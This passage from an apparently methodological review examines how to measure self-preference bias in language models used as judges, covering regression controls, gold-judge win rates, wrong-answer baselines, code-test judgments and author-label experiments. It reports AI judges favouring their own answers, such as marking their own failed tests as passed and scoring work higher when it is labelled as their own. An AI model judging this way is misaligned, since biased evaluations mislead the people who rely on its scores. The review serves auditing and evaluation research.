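Other violations do not make the two routes disagree. If B and C each took 0.6 points off A's answers and A gave itself no bonus, both routes would wrongly estimate A's self-preference at 0.6 points. Only outside evidence about quality, such as human ratings, could show that the bias came from B and C.

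Chae and colleagues used a version of this method for their ten judges of story ingredients:

score = constant + β × own + judge effect + author effect + effect of the individual set + noise

"Own" is 1 when a judge scores its own set and 0 otherwise, so β is the average self-preference of the whole panel. For all ten judges, β is 0.18 points, which is also the plain average of the ten comparisons with rivals. Those comparisons ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. So controlling for quality and severity changed the results for individual judges but not the panel average. Only removing the two flat judges, which put most of their ratings on two neighbouring scores, brought that average close to zero.

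Individual judges can be biased even when the average self-preference is near zero. When Chae and colleagues let self-preference vary between judges, they again found no significant average effect, but the standard deviation between judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points on the 7-point scale. Some judges may have raised the scores of their own answers by about half a point while others lowered theirs. This calculation included the two flat judges, which probably account for part of the spread.

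### Judges that compress the scale

The methods so far give wrong results for flat judges because they assume that one extra point of quality adds one point to every judge's score. Suppose judge C instead has a slope of 0.5 and an offset of 3, and favours nobody. It gives A's answers a 6, B's a 6.5 and its own a 5.5. Its score for its own answers is half a point above the human average, and its scores for the others are on average a quarter of a point below. The comparison with people would therefore give a self-preference of 0.75. The method without human ratings would give the same false result, because it predicts a score of 4.75 for C's own answers. If a flat judge had written the best answers, it would seem to mark itself down.

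Spiliopoulou and colleagues avoid this by estimating a separate slope for each judge:

judge's score = α + δ_j + β_j × human score + γ_j × own + λ × family + η_d + error

Here α + δ_j is the judge's offset and β_j is its slope. "Own" is 1 for the judge's own answers, so γ_j is its self-preference in points. "Family" is 1 for answers from other models by the same developer. η_d allows for criteria on which judges as a group score higher or lower than people. In the compressed example, judge C's scores for A and B lie on a line with a slope of 0.5. That line predicts 5.5 for C's own answers, so C's self-preference is correctly zero.

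Nine models from four developers answered 596 open-ended questions and summarisation tasks from public datasets. The same nine models scored all 5,364 answers on six criteria, including completeness and logical correctness. Three trained people also rated every answer on each criterion, and their average rating served as the human reference.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower, especially on faithfulness to the source text. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. But most answers scored above 0.90, so a difference of 0.02 could determine whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks higher.

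The pattern held up well when Spiliopoulou and colleagues changed the analysis. They controlled for answer length, treated the scores as ordered categories, and removed the two weakest models. They also replaced the human ratings with the average scores of LLM judges from other families. In a separate public dataset with crowdworker ratings, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 also favoured their own answers.

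Some of the individual results may still be due to chance. The study uses 90% confidence intervals, so nine independent tests of unbiased judges would produce at least one false positive 61% of the time. Nine judges also scored each answer on six criteria, but the standard errors don't allow for correlation between scores of the same answer, so the true margins of error are probably wider.

Noise in the human ratings is a more serious problem. It makes the slope look too low, so the regression removes too little of a strong author's lead in quality and counts the rest as self-preference. The false effect is approximately

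slope × (1 − reliability) × real lead in quality

The three raters' agreement averaged 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one rater's reliability is 0.28, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.54. With a slope of 1, a model whose answers were really 0.04 points better than the others would then seem to favour itself by 0.018 points, about as much as the reported effects.

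Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings could inflate their estimates of self-preference, but two of their results suggest that this does not fully explain them. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured itself although it is an older and probably weaker model, and the estimates were similar when the reference was the average of several LLM judges' scores instead of human ratings.

The regression also assumes that people and judges share other preferences, such as favouring long answers. If only the judge favours long answers and its own are short, this preference could offset its self-preference and hide it.

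### Comparing win rates with a gold judge

For pairwise comparisons, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, proposed the DBG score, the difference between a biased judge and a "gold" judge:

DBG = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold judge's win rate for the same answers

The gold judge was a majority vote of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of the three was a tested judge, though some of the tested judges came from the same developers. Each tested judge compared its own answers with another model's in both orders, on 500 prompts from each of three datasets.

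When Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each compared their own answers with the other's, Qwen preferred its own 52.3% of the time and Llama preferred its own 50.0% of the time. The gold judge preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time and Llama's 45.5%. Subtracting the gold judge's rate from each model's gives DBG scores of −2.2 points for Qwen and +4.5 for Llama. By this measure, Llama favours its own answers and Qwen does not, although Qwen chose its own more often.

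These scores depend on the gold judge being right. If its win rate for one model is too high, that model's DBG score is too low by the same amount and the rival's is too high by the same amount. Chen and colleagues' results happen to show this. The untuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B and 8B first scored 0.4 and 21.6 points. When they dropped DeepSeek-V3 from the gold panel for a later experiment, the 70B model's starting score rose by 2.9 points to 3.3 and the 8B model's fell by 2.9 points to 18.7.

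The sum of the two scores stayed at 22.0 because the gold judge cancels out. An auditor can therefore measure the total self-preference of two models without any reference, but needs one to work out how much of it belongs to each model.

Chen and colleagues checked the gold judge against people on 100 pairs of answers. The two chose the same winner in 74% of cases and gave the stronger model similar win rates, 66% and 63%. That is reassuring for large DBG scores, but 100 pairs are too few to rule out an error of several points. The scores also contain sampling noise. If a judge and the gold judge disagreed on a fifth of 500 questions, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way, so a score of 2 points would be indistinguishable from zero.

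Small models had much higher DBG scores than large ones. When Chen and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama 3.1 70B, the 0.5-billion-parameter version scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion version scored 2.1. They conclude that larger models are less biased and suggest that better judgment is the reason. But poor judgment can raise the DBG score without any favouritism. A small model that picked winners at random would score 45 points if the gold judge preferred that model's answers only 5% of the time. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that tiny models favour themselves, though they are a good reason not to use them as judges.

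The same DBG score can also represent different amounts of bias. Chen and colleagues model the chance that a judge picks its own answer as σ(quality gap + bias), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The curve is steepest when the answers are equally good. If the judge's answers would win 50% of the time without bias, a bias of 0.5 raises that to 62%, but if they would win 95% of the time, the same bias adds less than 2 points.

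Two judges in the study had DBG scores of exactly 4.8 points:

| Judge | Rival | Own win rate from gold judge | Own win rate from itself | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% | 53.8% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | QwQ-32B | 7.6% | 12.4% | 72% |

Odds (wins divided by losses) give a fairer comparison than percentage points. Measured in odds, Llama's bias was much larger, although random mistakes would also have raised its win rate against such a strong rival.

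Leaving out ties can also create a false effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred its own answers in 96.6% of the pairs on which it chose consistently, while the gold judge preferred Haiku's answers 88.0% of the time. But in more than 45% of pairs, Haiku's choice changed with the order of the answers. The remaining pairs were probably more one-sided, so the comparison is fair only if the gold judge's figure covers the same pairs. Chen and colleagues call this result tentative.

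### Comparing a judge with other judges on the same answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* is a study of medical answers that makes the comparison with outside judges in two ways. For one question, let s be the score that a judge gives an answer, averaged over five criteria, and let r be its rank from 1 (best) to 8:

Answer Score Bias = s from the author itself − average s from the seven outside judges

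Answer Rank Bias = average r from the seven outside judges − r from the author itself

Positive values of either suggest self-preference. Eight models from four developers answered 620 questions that US doctors had asked while treating patients. Every model then judged all eight answers to each question, without names and in random order. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and then ranked them. The middle columns of this table follow from the published win rates and average ranks:

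| Judge | Score bias | Own answers' rank from itself | Own answers' rank from outside judges | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.32 | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −0.75 | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +0.67 | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.02 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | +0.64 | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.55 | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
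| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.09 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.00 | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. Terra is probably a harsh judge that is less harsh on itself. If so, its negative score bias is the same error as judge C's −1.5 in the invented example. Severity cancels out across the panel, so the average score bias, +0.17 points on the 0–5 scale, is easier to interpret.

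A judge's severity doesn't affect ranks, because every judge has to assign the same eight places. *Conceptualizing and Assessing Self-Enhancement Bias* found that, with rankings, comparing how people see themselves with how others see them is equivalent to the method that removes both effects. It also warned that rankings have their own limitations.

A judge's accuracy affects its rank bias. Suppose Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answer every time. If it were also a perfect judge, it would always rank its own answer first, while less accurate judges would sometimes rank another answer higher. If those judges gave its answers an average rank of 2.0, Opus would have a rank bias of +1 without favouring itself. Its actual rank bias was +0.97, close to the highest possible value.

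At the other end, a judge that ranked the answers at random would give its own an average rank of 4.5. If outside judges ranked those answers 7.0, its rank bias would be +2.5. The results for the two Qwen models may therefore be due to weaker judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much clearer case of self-preference. Outside judges ranked its answers near the middle, so accuracy alone is unlikely to explain why it moved them up three places.

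One judge's self-preference can also raise another judge's rank bias. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rank for itself was so high that it must have put its own answer first on more than half the questions. On those questions, it ranked Claude Opus 5 second or lower, which made Opus's high ranking of itself look more generous by comparison.

The study also reports how often each judge ranked its own answer above a rival's. This rate depends on the quality of the answers as well as any bias. In a second experiment, with 200 simulated consultations, the rate for Qwen3.5 122B fell from 72.6% when judges saw two turns of the conversation to 29.9% when they saw eight. Its rank bias changed much less, from +0.62 to +0.41. Qwen's conversations had become worse relative to the other models', but Qwen still ranked them higher than outside judges did.

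Across all eight judges, the average rank bias was +1.22 places on the doctors' questions and between +0.53 and +0.62 in the consultations. It was +1.26 on 100 of the doctors' questions when the judges ranked answers without any criteria. These figures are strong evidence that the models rank their own answers higher than other models do. It is less certain whether the answers deserve the higher ranks, because the doctors had not yet finished their ratings. If doctors valued something in the GPT answers that the other models missed, part of the effect would reflect better judgment rather than bias. Questions with checkable answers can help settle this.

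### Audits that found little or no self-preference

Several teams have checked the judges in their own benchmarks and found no worrying self-preference. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on tasks from German public administration, such as summarising documents. To check for self-preference, they had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 score the same 200 outputs on each measure of quality. Each judge had written 40 of them, and other models had written the remaining 80.

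Dalerci and colleagues compared each judge's scores for its own outputs with its scores for other models' outputs, and with the other judges' scores for the same outputs. They found no significant self-preference after accounting for quality. For example, all three judges gave Mistral's outputs the highest scores for factual correctness, so the high scores Mistral gave its own outputs were probably justified. They conclude that developers need not worry about favouritism when choosing a judge.

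That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. With 40 of a judge's own outputs and 160 others, the comparison with rivals can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The comparison with outside judges doesn't account for how severely each judge scores. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest faithfulness score on 90% of the outputs and averaged 0.823, compared with 0.898 for Mistral. If it had added 0.05 points to its own outputs, it would probably still have scored them lower than Mistral did. Since all three judges scored the same outputs, the method that sets aside their own scores would have been a better test.

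In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on investigating hacked computers. Three of those models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, also served as the judges. For several of the models tested, Wang and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the average of all three judges. The judges differed mainly in severity, with GPT the harshest, and none gave noticeably higher scores to models from its own family.

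This comparison handles severity well, because a harsh judge falls below the average for every author. But the average includes the judge's own score, so the comparison understates any bonus the judge gives itself. In the invented example, judge A is 1.4 points above the three-judge average on its own answers and 1 point above it on the others, so its self-preference looks like 0.4 instead of 0.6. Judges B and C each seem to favour themselves by 0.1. Comparing A's scores with the average of the other two judges on all answers would give the full 0.6.

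*SecRespond* should show less favouritism than the medical study because security experts wrote 280 specific checkpoints, such as whether a report found a particular malicious file, which leave less room for subjective judgement. A human expert also graded 600 results, and the judges' average scores correlated at 0.96 with the expert's. High overall agreement could still hide a small bonus for models from a judge's own family. Wang and colleagues could check this with their existing grades by calculating each judge's gap from the expert separately for its own family and for the other models.

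*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports a similar result more cautiously. One of its four judges, GPT-OSS-120b, had also written some of the summaries. Its verdicts on its own summaries were within 1.5 percentage points of the other three judges' in all four versions of the test, and slightly less favourable than theirs in three.

The study also tested for a subtler form of favouritism, in which a judge avoids calling a tie when its own summary is in the pair. GPT-OSS-120b instead declared slightly more ties on those pairs, by 3.1 points with one prompt layout and 0.8 with the other. The study treats this result as specific to its setting because it could test only one judge, had no human reference, and could have detected a bias as large as the usual disagreement between judges but not a smaller one. A confidence interval is more useful than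 a p-value for a result like this, because it shows how large a bias the audit could have missed.

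## Finding out whether apparent self-preference is favouritism

A judge can still seem to favour its own answers after the auditor has allowed for its severity and compared it with outside judges. There are four common explanations, and each has its own test:

| Explanation | Test | Sign of favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's answers are better | Use questions with checkable answers, or pairs of equally good answers | It picks its own answer when that answer is wrong or no better |
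| The judge can't tell right from wrong on questions it failed | Swap its wrong answer for another model's wrong answer | It votes for its own wrong answer more often |
| The judge rewards familiar text | Compare answers that are equally predictable to the judge | It still prefers its own |
| The judge recognises its own answers, or someone tells it who wrote them | Keep the answer and change the label | The score follows the label |

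A judge isn't favouring itself if it rates its own answers higher because they are better or because a hard question confuses it. Familiarity or recognition, however, could be why a judge does favour itself. A judge that isn't told who wrote an answer can only react to the text, so any favouritism has to work through the answer's wording or content.

### Questions with checkable answers

The most direct way to find out whether a judge is right to prefer its own answers is to use questions that a program can mark. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* with 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 lines. (This is not the team that proposed the DBG score.) The models answered mathematics problems from MATH-500, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and programming tasks from MBPP+. Each model then compared its own answers with those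 of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

The useful pairs are those in which exactly one answer is right. Suppose there are 100 of them. The judge's own answer is right in 90, and it picks that answer in 85 of those. Its own answer is wrong in the other 10, and it picks it in 6. Two measures follow:

deserved share = own right answers picked / all own answers picked = 85 / 91 = 93%

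harmful rate = own wrong answers picked / all own wrong answers = 6 / 10 = 60%

Models that did better on the tasks also preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. Most of their votes for their own answers were deserved, including 96.6% of Qwen2.5 72B's on MATH-500. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models favour themselves mostly because their answers are better.

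That describes the outcome fairly, but it is weak evidence of how well Qwen judged. A judge that always picked its own answer would have a deserved share equal to the share of pairs in which it was right. Qwen's harmful rate on MATH-500 was 86%. Together, the two figures imply that Qwen was right in roughly 96% of the pairs, so it could have had almost the same deserved share without reading the other answer.

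The harmful rate is more informative, and it tended to rise with ability, most clearly on MATH-500 and MMLU. Chen and colleagues suggest that capable models are more confident in their answers even when they are wrong. But the harmful rate covers only questions that the judge itself got wrong, and we should expect it to judge badly on those. A model that answers 54 to 7 × 8, for example, will probably mark 54 as correct whoever wrote it.

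### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a baseline for this problem. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia. The judge answered Sydney and a rival answered Canberra. The test then has four steps:

1. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
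2. Find other models that also got the question wrong, put their answers in place of the judge's, and repeat the comparison with the same rival answer.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first.
4. Average the differences over all the questions the judge failed, and use a paired t-test to check whether the average is above zero.

In symbols, for a question that the judge failed,

excess = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

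If the judge is only confused, it should be equally confused by both wrong answers, and the excess should be about zero. These are the results for MMLU, with the middle column worked out from the other two:

| Judge | Votes for own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 |
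| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8% | 39.5% | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |

Qwen2.5 3B voted for its own wrong answers more than half the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers nearly as often, so its high rate is little evidence of favouritism. Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers more often than for other models' wrong answers. Ordinary error accounts for about two thirds of the rate at which it chose its own, and the remaining 23 percentage points are evidence of favouritism.

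Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to reruns of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. According to their abstract, only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant. In their main results table, 28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset pass the test, about the same share, so the 51% refers to whole experiments, not single votes. Many reports of self-preference therefore fail a fair comparison, but the 28 that pass are far more than the three or so that chance alone would produce in 54 tests at the 5% level.

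Whether a result passes depends on the number of wrong answers as well as the size of the effect, so the pass rate doesn't show that half of all self-preference is real. Llama 3.1 8B passed on MBPP+ with an excess of 1.0 point, while Qwen2.5 7B narrowly failed on MATH-500 with an excess of 9.4 points because it had only 29 wrong answers.

The paper's abstract and main text contradict each other about its other headline figure, 89.6%. The abstract says the surviving results cover 89.6% of the total self-preference, but the main text says ordinary judging error accounts for 89.6% and only 10.4% exceeds the baseline. The results table supports the main text, since the baseline reduced the raw rates by 89.6% on average when four results on news summaries are excluded.

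This figure supports the claim that raw harmful rates are mostly judging error. But the average includes judges that preferred other models' wrong answers to their own, such as Llama 3.2 3B, whose rate on MMLU fell by 167%. Those results offset some of the favouritism found elsewhere. Among the 28 results that passed the test, the average reduction was about 75%, so about a quarter of the raw rate remained.

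### Does the baseline isolate authorship?

Replacing the judge's answer with a stand-in's can change what the answer says as well as who wrote it. A judge that wrongly treats Sydney as Australia's capital may vote for Sydney over Canberra but not for Melbourne over Canberra. This would look like self-preference even if the factual error were the only cause. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise. They also found little change when they excluded stand-ins from the judge's own model family, which the judge might also favour, making the excess look too small.

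The baseline is less convincing for open-ended tasks, where one losing answer can be much better than another. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 18 to 23 points below zero, an apparent bias against their own summaries. The stand-ins for GPT-4 included two newer models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

The baseline also affects whether a judge appears to favour itself less when it reasons before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning reduced the harmful rate, while Roytburg and colleagues call the effect inconsistent. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests on MMLU, reasoning raised the raw rate for four of the five judges, but the excess over the baseline fell for all five. For Llama 3.3 70B, the raw rate rose from 65.4% to 68.2%, while the excess fell from 23.3 to 9.7 percentage points. The comparison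 is rough because the runs with reasoning included many more wrong answers, but an auditor who looked only at the raw rates would have concluded that reasoning increased favouritism.

### Shared mistakes in code

The largest apparent self-preference comes from programming. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models write programs for 177 problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model then judged whether every program would pass each of the problem's tests, and running the programs gave the true result. Their measure is a ratio:

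ratio = share of own failed tests marked as passed / average share for unrelated models' failed tests

GPT-5 marked 38% of its own failed tests as passed (128 of 337), about 20 times the 1.9% share for unrelated models' failed tests. GPT-5 was the best programmer of the 12 models, so its mistakes may have been harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing programs that the whole panel found about equally hard to judge. The ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands, while in the easiest band GPT-5 made no errors in its own favour. When they compared only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, the ratio ranged from 5 to 12, depending on the other model.

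So difficulty doesn't explain the gap, but GPT-5 repeating its own mistakes might. If it misreads a problem when writing a program, it may well misread the problem again when judging that program. Another model's program could fail the same test because of a bug that GPT-5 easily detects. To separate this effect from favouritism, the auditor would have to compare programs that fail in the same way, for example by giving the same wrong output.

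The results on IFEval fit this explanation. IFEval checks simple instructions that are hard to misread, such as "no commas", and all 12 judges had ratios between 0.98 and 1.47. GPT-5 had the highest, but that ratio is based on only 7 errors in 32 failed checks, and its confidence interval includes 1.

### Pairs of equal quality

Most tasks that LLM judges mark have no single right answer. For these tasks, an auditor can look for pairs of equally good answers and check whether the judge keeps choosing its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 models and 100 AlpacaEval questions in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*.

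Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five criteria. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones in both orders, and a vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, it compared pairs of other models' answers that were equal to each other and to its own. One answer in each pair was the target, and the baseline is how often the judge chose the target both times:

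self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing the target

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the target | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three had results close to zero. A result near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B almost never chose the same answer in both orders, so its choices couldn't consistently favour any model. Yang and colleagues screened for this problem with pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better. Llama picked the better answer 51% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance.

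Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of inconsistent verdicts but not the effect of general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although the paper says it removes both. The target is just as likely to be the longer answer as the shorter one, so a taste for length cancels out of the baseline. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 80% of pairs. It will choose the target in about 40% of all pairs, whatever its tastes. If it likes bullet points and also writes them, it might choose its own answer 70% of the time and get a score of +0.30, even if it would reward anyone's bullet points equally.

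The pairs may not be equal either. The two scoring models correlated at only 0.66, and three human experts agreed with the split into equal and unequal pairs in 79.8% of cases, on a sample chosen to be difficult. When scores are this noisy, a stronger model's answer tends to be better than a weaker model's answer with the same score. Suppose one model's answers average 9 and another's average 7.5, and two of their answers get the same score. Chance has probably lowered the stronger model's score or raised the weaker model's. With a correlation of 0.66 between the two scorers, the stronger model's answer would be better by about 0.3 points, which is more than the 0.25-point limit for treating answers as equal.

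### Do stronger models favour themselves more?

Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference, although they say in their introduction that stronger models often show more of it. Self-preference is also only weakly linked to judging ability. Across the 20 models, its correlation with accuracy on the clear-cut pairs is about 0.17, which is well within what chance could produce. Of the 13 models that chose correctly at least 80% of the time, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others and three were roughly neutral. The data do support a narrower warning that a judge that is good at spotting the better answer can still be partial.

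The evidence for the claim is better within model families. In the MMLU results above, the excess over the wrong-answer baseline rose with each increase in size from Qwen2.5 3B to 72B, and the Llama models showed a similar pattern. However, these models are from 2024, and on MATH-500 none of the four Llama judges had a positive excess.

The equal-quality results don't necessarily contradict the view that strong models prefer their own answers because those answers are better. A model can be right to choose its own answer most of the time and still choose it too often when the two answers are equally good or its own is wrong. It is still unclear whether LongCat's +0.307 comes from favouritism or from pairs that weren't actually equal in quality.

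Other judges could help to show whether LongCat favours its own answers or just writes better ones. If its answers are better, other judges should also choose them more than half the time in the same pairs, whereas if LongCat is partial, they should split about evenly. Yang and colleagues probably have much of this data already, since every judge compared pairs of other models' answers. People should also compare a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer, because LLM judges may share preferences that people don't.

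### Recognising its own writing

The best-known proposed cause of self-preference is that judges recognise their own output. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on summaries of 2,000 news articles. Each model compared two unlabelled summaries, one of them its own. In one task it had to pick the summary it had written, and in another it had to pick the better summary.

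GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 at recognising its own summaries. To test whether self-recognition causes self-preference, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 extra training that changed how well they recognised their own text, then measured their preferences again. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. The pattern held when the researchers trained the models on one set of articles and tested them on the other.

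Extra training can change many things about a model, so the researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. They found the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. This makes it less likely that a special side effect of recognition training explains the relationship, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Any training could change how sensitive a model is to style, which could affect both recognition and preference.

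The preferences are also in doubt, because this is the experiment in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fell below zero on the wrong-answer baseline. If the baseline is right, there was no favouritism for recognition to explain, but the newer stand-ins make that result hard to trust.

Pombal and colleagues looked at the same link in newer models. They asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer, and calculated the ratio separately for the answers the judges claimed and those they didn't. On the programming tests, it was 1.88 for claimed answers and 0.72 for the rest. On IFEval, it was 1.16 and 1.09, which are too close to separate. All of these answers were the judge's own, so the programming result fits the recognition theory. But the result would be the same if judges tended to claim any answer they rated highly. An auditor could check this by also asking judges whether they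 wrote other models' answers. If a judge claims the ones it rates highly, its claims reflect its ratings rather than recognition.

### Rewarding familiar text

Judges might instead prefer text that they find predictable, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

According to Chae and colleagues, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in 2024 that self-preference is a preference for text with low perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, for example, the perplexity is 4. If the theory is right, a judge should give the same extra credit to an answer from another source that it finds as predictable as its own.

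Later evidence doesn't settle the question. Pombal and colleagues split their judges' answers into four groups by perplexity and found no consistent pattern, but their margins of error were so wide that they could have missed a moderate effect.

Chae and colleagues use their story-ingredient test to argue that familiarity does not explain apparent self-preference. Every model chose its set from the same 200 ready-made sentences, so no set carried the style of the model that chose it. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by guessing. If judges liked what was familiar, they should have preferred their own sets. On average they did not, once the analysis left out the two flat judges.

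This is good evidence against a general preference for familiar *choices*. It is weaker evidence about perplexity, which depends on wording, because the experiment was designed to remove differences in wording.

### True and false author labels

An auditor can test how knowing the author affects a judge's preference by changing only the author label on an answer. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on two summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preferences on one of the two sets of articles.

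Labels with real model names can also affect scores through the models' reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), text labelled "Claude" scored higher and text labelled "Gemini" scored lower, whichever model wrote it. Gemini gave its own text low scores under true labels but gave high scores to text labelled "Claude". A test with real names can therefore make Claude appear biased towards its own text and Gemini biased against its own, when both are responding to the same reputations.

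In August 2026, Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by naming no models. The labels said only that a set of story ingredients was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". For each of the ten judges, they picked 40 pairs made up of one of its own sets and one from another model, which the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored each set three times under each label. Half of the labels were false. These are the average scores on the 7-point scale:

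| | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own sets | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Other models' sets | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by 0.43 points, and the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with scores given without labels, six judges raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their "own" sets, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but its "own" by less.

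This is the clearest evidence of favouritism so far, because the same set gets a different score when only the claimed author changes. The near-zero effect of the true author is much less informative, because Chae and colleagues chose pairs that each judge had already scored alike, which removed most of that effect in advance. The result therefore can't show that judges are fair when nobody tells them who wrote what.

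The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. An auditor who checks only the overall score could miss these opposing effects.

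## Testing for unequal treatment of other authors, model families and languages

A judge that scores its own answers fairly can still score other answers unequally. It may favour models from the same developer or give the same text a higher score in Hindi than in English.

### Comparing the gaps

The basic test compares the judge's scores with human scores. For each answer, the auditor subtracts the average human score from the judge's score, then averages these gaps for each author. If the average gap is −0.6 for each of three authors, the judge is harsh but treats them alike. If the gaps are −0.1, −0.6 and −1.1, the judge is just as harsh overall, but it favors the first author over the third by a full point.

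A permutation test can show whether such differences could be due to chance. When all the authors answered the same questions, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the gaps among the authors within each question and counts how often the largest and smallest average gaps across authors are at least as far apart as in the real data. Starting with this single test is better than comparing every pair of authors, because ten authors make 45 pairs, and each comparison could produce a false alarm.

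One favoured author can also make the others look badly treated. Suppose the gaps for four authors are +1, 0, 0 and 0. The judge's average gap is 0.25, so the first author appears 0.75 points above average and the other three 0.25 below. Recalculating the average without the author who stands out corrects this. Test designers call this purification, and Sunkavalli used it when comparing essay judges across collections of essays.

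The groups can also be the people a text is about. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech, using a ten-item questionnaire. They analyzed the ratings with the many-facet Rasch model, using fixed values from human ratings for how hateful each comment is and how hard each item is to endorse. A rater that is reluctant to call anything hateful has high severity. To look for unequal treatment, the auditor adds a term for each combination of rater and target group. A rater's terms are all zero if it is equally reluctant about every group. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the target group affected the models' ratings differently than it affected people's.

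### How scale compression imitates unfairness

Consider a judge that gives every answer a score of

5 + 0.5 × (quality − 5)

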